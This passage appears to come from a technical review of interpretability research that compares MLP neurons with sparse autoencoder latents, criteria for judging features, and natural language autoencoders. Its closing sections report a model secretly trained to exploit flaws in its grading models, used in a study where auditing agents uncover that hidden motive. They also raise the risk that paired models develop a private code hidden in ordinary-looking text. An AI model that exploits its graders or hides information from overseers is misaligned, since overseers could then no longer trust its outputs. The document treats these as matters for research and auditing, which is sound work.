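SAEs became popular partly because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Several researchers now think this was a mistake, at least for neurons in MLP blocks, the parts of a language model's layers that compute thousands of neurons at once. An MLP block's output is the sum of each neuron's value times a fixed output direction. This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, with neurons as latents and output directions as atoms, except that neuron values can be negative and the error is zero. It is still unclear whether the neurons are sparse and nameable enough to replace a learned dictionary.

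Cammarata makes the broadest case for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and calls the argument a working hypothesis. He helped find the original evidence for superposition, a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread the circuit, because no later neuron reads out that combination of dog neurons.

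Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural features but the same size and data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader concepts, such as all cars rather than particular kinds, whereas under superposition we would expect them to combine unrelated concepts.

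For language models, Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons that gradually extend to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counted a neuron's positive and negative values separately, found that about 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job. They are therefore weaker evidence than the retrained image model, where the same standard gave very different results before and after the change.

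The companion technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role in the network's computations, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

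Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used them to tell whether a passage would activate the neuron, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- Values predicted from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, when it was strongly active.
- The descriptions helped produce texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

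The detection score relies on random text, so it has the same weakness as *SAEBench*'s description score. The repair test is more convincing because it depends on how strongly the neuron activates on each token and how that activation affects the model's output.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron can look polysemantic from its inputs and still have a consistent effect on the output. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded both to questions about a password-cracking tool and to questions about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promoted the word "John", for John the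 Ripper and the apostle John. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replies to the sparsity result by measuring how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the Qwen3, OLMo and Granite families, though by much less in Granite. The number of neurons matters more than the share to someone trying to follow a computation.

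Goodfire's figure also leaves out one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert's neurons, the share that Tigges and colleagues had kept rose from about 8% to 18%, although ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed selective largely because each expert received only certain kinds of tokens. Nobody has reported checking for this in the model Goodfire studied. The reply doesn't test Cammarata's 90% estimate, so it mainly challenges the claim that neurons are sparse rather than the claim that they are nameable.

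Even if MLP neurons are clean, SAEs may still be useful elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition probably occurs in the residual stream, where the need for it is greater, but not in the neurons, where it would create too much noise. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, take the more traditional view that neurons are polysemantic. They add that even perfectly separated features would have to communicate through the narrow residual stream, which can create connections between unrelated features. However, they assume that neurons are polysemantic rather than test it, so their view isn't evidence against Goodfire's results.

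If neurons are the right units, researchers don't need to learn a dictionary for an MLP block. A good objective would keep the neurons' output directions fixed and, for each token, select the fewest neurons that preserve the network's output. For the residual stream, an SAE could use a prior that favors atoms close to those output directions. The neuron and manifold views could both be right, since neurons could tile a curve as latents do. Three of the five researchers on Goodfire's technical study also worked on the manifold paper.

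The neuron view would be much weaker if a learned dictionary predicted the effects of interventions better with the same number of active units, or if the view's descriptions of neurons failed on unusual text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing on gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behavior, system prompts, attempts to bypass safety training, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A description that predicts a neuron's behavior on ordinary web text could easily fail on these, and they are some of the cases in which researchers most want to know what a model is doing.

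## What a feature should be judged against

Researchers can't yet say whether a network's true units are directions, manifolds or neurons, but they can decide what they want latents to do. They might want latents to match concepts people already have, describe activations in few bits, or reveal things nobody had thought to look for. They could also drop latents and describe each activation in words. Each of these goals favors a different training objective.

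### Matching human concepts

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as the set of inputs it applies to. A latent also defines a set, the inputs that activate it, and a group of latents defines the set of inputs that activate all of them at once. We can then judge a latent by comparing its set with the concept's, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish three increasingly strong requirements.

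For example, suppose an activation is a single number that tracks the temperature a text describes. Cold texts lie between 0 and 1, mild texts between 2.5 and 3.5, and hot texts between 5 and 6. Latent A is active above 2, and latent B is active below 4.

- **Detection** requires every text with the concept to activate the latent. Latent A detects mild texts, although it is active on hot texts too.
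- **Separation** also requires every other text in the data to be excluded. Neither latent separates mild texts alone, but the pair does, because only mild texts activate both.
- **Approximation** extends the comparison to activations that the data don't contain. The pair is active from 2 to 4, twice the width of the mild range. If new activations fell evenly between 0 and 6, the pair would wrongly include one in six. Moving the two boundaries to 2.5 and 3.5 would fix this.

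No group of ReLU latents, however large, can separate a concept if some activation without the concept is a weighted average of activations with it. "Extreme temperatures" is one such concept, because the mild value 3 is the average of the extreme values 0.5 and 5.5. The theorems also establish only whether suitable latents could exist, not whether training would find them.

Under this definition, a good objective rewards overlap between activation sets and labelled sets, measured for instance by F1. It could score groups of latents as well as single ones. On image and review data, combining several latents gave the best ReLU score for 13 of 15 concepts, although a single TopK latent gave the best overall score for 12 of the 15.

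Existing SAEs do poorly by this standard. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and, for each letter, found the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. The latent closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. One latent for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to represent something like "b near the start". A written rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so a description can be wrong even if it scores well on held-out tokens.

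But a latent that matches human labels poorly can still be meaningful. When one latent's activation set fell mostly within that of another fairly specific latent, the second represented a broader category 70% of the time, such as news media for Reuters and CNN. The SAEs' hierarchy was sensible but only partly followed the human one. Judging latents against human labels therefore favors the researcher's categories, even if the network uses different ones.

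### Tying latents to labels

The most direct way to make latents match human concepts is to include concept labels in the loss. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) does this with Guided SAE, the method that Deshpande contrasts with the DPSAE. Guided SAE reserves one latent for each labelled concept, limits latent values to between 0 and 1, and adds a cross-entropy term to the squared error. If a token has the concept, this term is 0.11 when the reserved latent is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. The remaining latents have no labels and only help with reconstruction.

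They trained the SAE on Llama-3-8B with labels for toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information. They scored monosemanticity by multiplying the accuracy of the best single latent by the average of two numbers. The first is higher when removing that latent sharply lowers accuracy, and the second is higher when adding more latents raises accuracy only slightly.

| | Ordinary SAE | Guided SAE |
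|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best latent | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Monosemanticity score, all concepts | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Monosemanticity score, toxicity | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Monosemanticity score, private information | 0.28 | 0.62 |

An ordinary SAE needed 41 latents on average to match the accuracy of one guided latent. The comparison favors Guided SAE because only it saw the labels during training. Like k-latent probes, the score can miss unrelated concepts that activate the latent. Toxicity improved least, possibly because it covers several things, such as hate speech and profanity.

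A guided latent is close to an ordinary probe with an atom attached. Its accuracy shows that the concept can be read from the activation, which a probe would also show. The atom is useful for steering, but its advantage was small. For reducing toxicity, Guided SAE had a success rate of 0.98, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary SAE and 0.97 for two simpler steering methods. Stronger guidance also slightly worsened reconstruction.

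Labels can come from the network itself instead of from people. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) supervise a block of latents this way. A small classifier has to reproduce the class the network predicted, such as "sports" for a news story, using only that block. The individual latents have no labels. Another loss term penalizes latents that are active on more than about 10% of sentences.

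This resembles a task prior, the classifier, combined with a code prior, the penalty on frequent activation. The classifier mainly gave the latents more influence over the network's predictions, while the penalty made the sentences that activated each latent more similar. Across seven language models, the latents in the full method were active on 8–10% of sentences, compared with 18–45% for an ordinary TopK SAE. Removing one latent changed the network's prediction more often in six of the seven models. A separate sentence encoder measured the similarity, so the result doesn't directly show that people would find the latents easier to name.

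The more concepts the labels define in advance, the fewer are left to discover. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) defines all the concepts beforehand, so none are left. *CASL* (2026) trains an ordinary SAE first and then learns which latents correspond to chosen concepts. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, 2026) removes the less useful latents from an SAE and adds new ones for concepts that the user wants. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2026) fixes the positions of a few concepts, using labels on fewer than 0.1% of examples for each, and leaves the positions of the others to be learned in training.

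Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) argue that supervised and unsupervised methods learn the same kind of object, a set of directions that combine with non-negative weights, and differ only in how they select it. In that sense, labels are one more prior on the dictionary. They guarantee that certain concepts get a latent, but they can't reveal concepts that nobody labeled.

### Short descriptions

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, offer a standard that needs no labels. They imagine using an SAE to send activations to a friend. They send the decoder only once, so for a large dataset the codes account for nearly all the bits. Among SAEs whose error is below a chosen limit, the best is the one that needs the fewest bits. This applies the minimum-description-length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor.

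An efficient encoding uses −log₂ p bits for a message with probability p, so the code prior's penalty, −log p(z), is already a description length, apart from its units and the rounding of latent values. With the spike-and-slab prior, switching on a latent that is active on 1% of tokens added ln 99 to the loss, which is 6.6 bits. An L1 penalty corresponds to a distribution chosen before training, whereas Ayonrinde and colleagues measure how each latent is distributed afterwards. They then sum the latents' entropies, the average number of bits needed to encode each one.

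Each active latent takes roughly log₂ m bits to identify among m latents, plus some bits for its value. At 7 bits per value, a public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have a separate atom for every possible 128-token text, so that only one latent is ever active. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but the formula gives about 2,006. Both figures are higher than the SAE's, but the SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, while sending all 768 numbers or using this dictionary would be exact.

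Ayonrinde and colleagues used this measure to choose among SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, all with about the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments. Choosing the lowest L0 would have picked a wide SAE with few active latents, but SAEs of that kind memorized something close to whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest descriptions was between these extremes, and its atoms looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

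Description length can also favor the clean dictionary in the earlier four-token example, where an atom for two concepts together made the code sparser. The table compares the two dictionaries when each concept is present on half of all tokens:

| | Separate atoms | With an added atom for both concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Both present on 25% of tokens: L0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both present on 25% of tokens: bits | 2.00 | 2.43 |
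| Both present on 45% of tokens: L0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Both present on 45% of tokens: bits | 2.00 | 1.57 |

L0 favors the combined atom in both cases, while description length favors it only when the concepts nearly always occur together. Minimizing description length therefore discourages some of the mixing that sparsity rewards, but strongly correlated concepts can still end up in one latent.

Absorption is harder to prevent. Suppose 20% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds. Separate latents for "animal" and "bird" take 1.19 bits, while latents for "bird" and "other animal" take only 0.94, so the measure favors the absorbed version. If the bird latent is encoded only when the animal latent is on, the clean hierarchy takes 0.92 bits and becomes the shorter option. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend tree-shaped SAEs for this reason, and the calculation suggests that the measure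 favors clean parent latents only with such a structure.

A short description can still be hard to understand, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require what they call independent additivity. A person should be able to understand each latent alone and then combine the explanations, as "big", "blue" and "ball" combine into "big blue ball". Otherwise people would have to study latents in combination, and 25,000 latents form over 300 million pairs, too many to study one by one. A linear decoder adds the latents' decoder vectors together, but their meanings may not combine in the same way. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports preliminary evidence against this kind of additivity in ordinary text, where controlled changes in meaning did not produce matching changes in the set of active latents.

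The method also only selects among finished SAEs, so it requires training many of them. Ayonrinde and colleagues did not add the entropy to the loss, which they leave for future work. They tested the selection method only on digits, so it's unclear whether choosing the SAE with the shortest description would also give the most nameable latents in a language model.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

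Peng and colleagues judge SAEs by the tasks they suit. In the probing and steering studies where SAEs did poorly, the researcher starts with a concept and uses the SAE to detect or promote it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to questions whose answer is a concept. That concept may already be familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it makes people click on headlines.

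The position paper's first example is an earlier study by Movva and others, which searched for concepts that predict how many readers engage with a headline. The researchers trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. They treated each description as a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. Movva also co-wrote the position paper, so this part of the evidence isn't independent.

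The other example is about how a language model writes rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which ended in "rabbit". Experiments that changed the latent confirmed that the model was planning ahead. The latent had to be specific to "rabbit", because a latent for animals in general would not have shown that the model had chosen a rhyme.

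An unreliable latent does less harm in discovery than in detection. A latent that misses half the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but it can still lead researchers to hypothesize that headlines about protests are related to engagement. They can then label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. The test has to use new data because the search produces false leads. Among 10,000 latents unrelated to engagement, about 500 would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

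This argument suggests comparing objectives by how many of the hypotheses from their latents hold up, so the best SAE could differ from one question to the next. It doesn't imply any particular loss function. A latent's usefulness also isn't evidence about the network's own features. A confirmed hypothesis about headlines is evidence about headlines and readers, even if the embedding model never uses the direction of the latent that suggested it.

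Peng and colleagues discuss two objections to their division between known and unknown concepts. Some researchers think the most important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts. Others might find the division too strict, since newer methods have made SAEs more competitive on known concepts. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may become useful for both kinds of concept.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

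An SAE can only describe an activation with the latents it has. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replace the list of latents with text in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They use two language models, both based on the one under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor predicts the original activation from the description alone. The loss is the squared error between the original and predicted activations.

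The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients can't pass through the written text, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Training raised the share of variance explained from about 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8.

The descriptions also became more informative. On five tests where the researchers knew something the activation should contain, scores improved during training for all three Claude models studied. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. But writing quality declined steadily.

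Better reconstruction therefore came with more informative text, but it didn't make the text readable by itself. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained both models on summaries written by another Claude model. In early experiments without this step, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The reward also included a KL penalty, which normally keeps a model close to its starting behavior. The loss therefore resembles a variational SAE's, which adds a penalty for departing from a prior to the squared error. Here the prior is a language model's distribution over descriptions, which favors plausible ones.

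This prior is much richer than a preference for few active latents, and it has its own biases. For the summaries, Claude was instructed to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. Their style of short paragraphs under bold headings persisted throughout training. The verbalizer may also have learned what such summaries usually contain, including things that weren't in the activation.

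The two models could develop a private code. A few hundred tokens can carry thousands of bits, so harmless-looking text could hide information in its wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the gap didn't grow during training, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning. They still expect that enough further training would produce a private code.

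False statements are a more immediate problem. One description of a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Such errors were common, and training did not reduce them. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred across several tokens. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for claims about what the model believes.

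They can test those claims by intervening. For the rabbit couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words in a description to fit "mouse", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to Claude Opus 4.6's activations changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. They also replaced "reward" with "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often. The descriptions therefore captured something the model used, though parts of them may be false.

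An auditing experiment compared how well natural language autoencoders and SAEs helped AI agents discover a model's hidden motive. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in the models that grade its answers. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could work out this motive without seeing the training data, but SAEs did not reliably help. The SAEs had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

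This is evidence against relying on SAEs for discovery, but the comparison was uneven. Both tools were trained on general text that didn't mention the flaws, but the verbalizer and reconstructor started as copies of the altered model, so their weights already contained what it had learned about the flaws. The SAE didn't have this advantage. The choice of layer also mattered, since an autoencoder trained two-thirds of the way through the network revealed particular habits but not the motive behind them.
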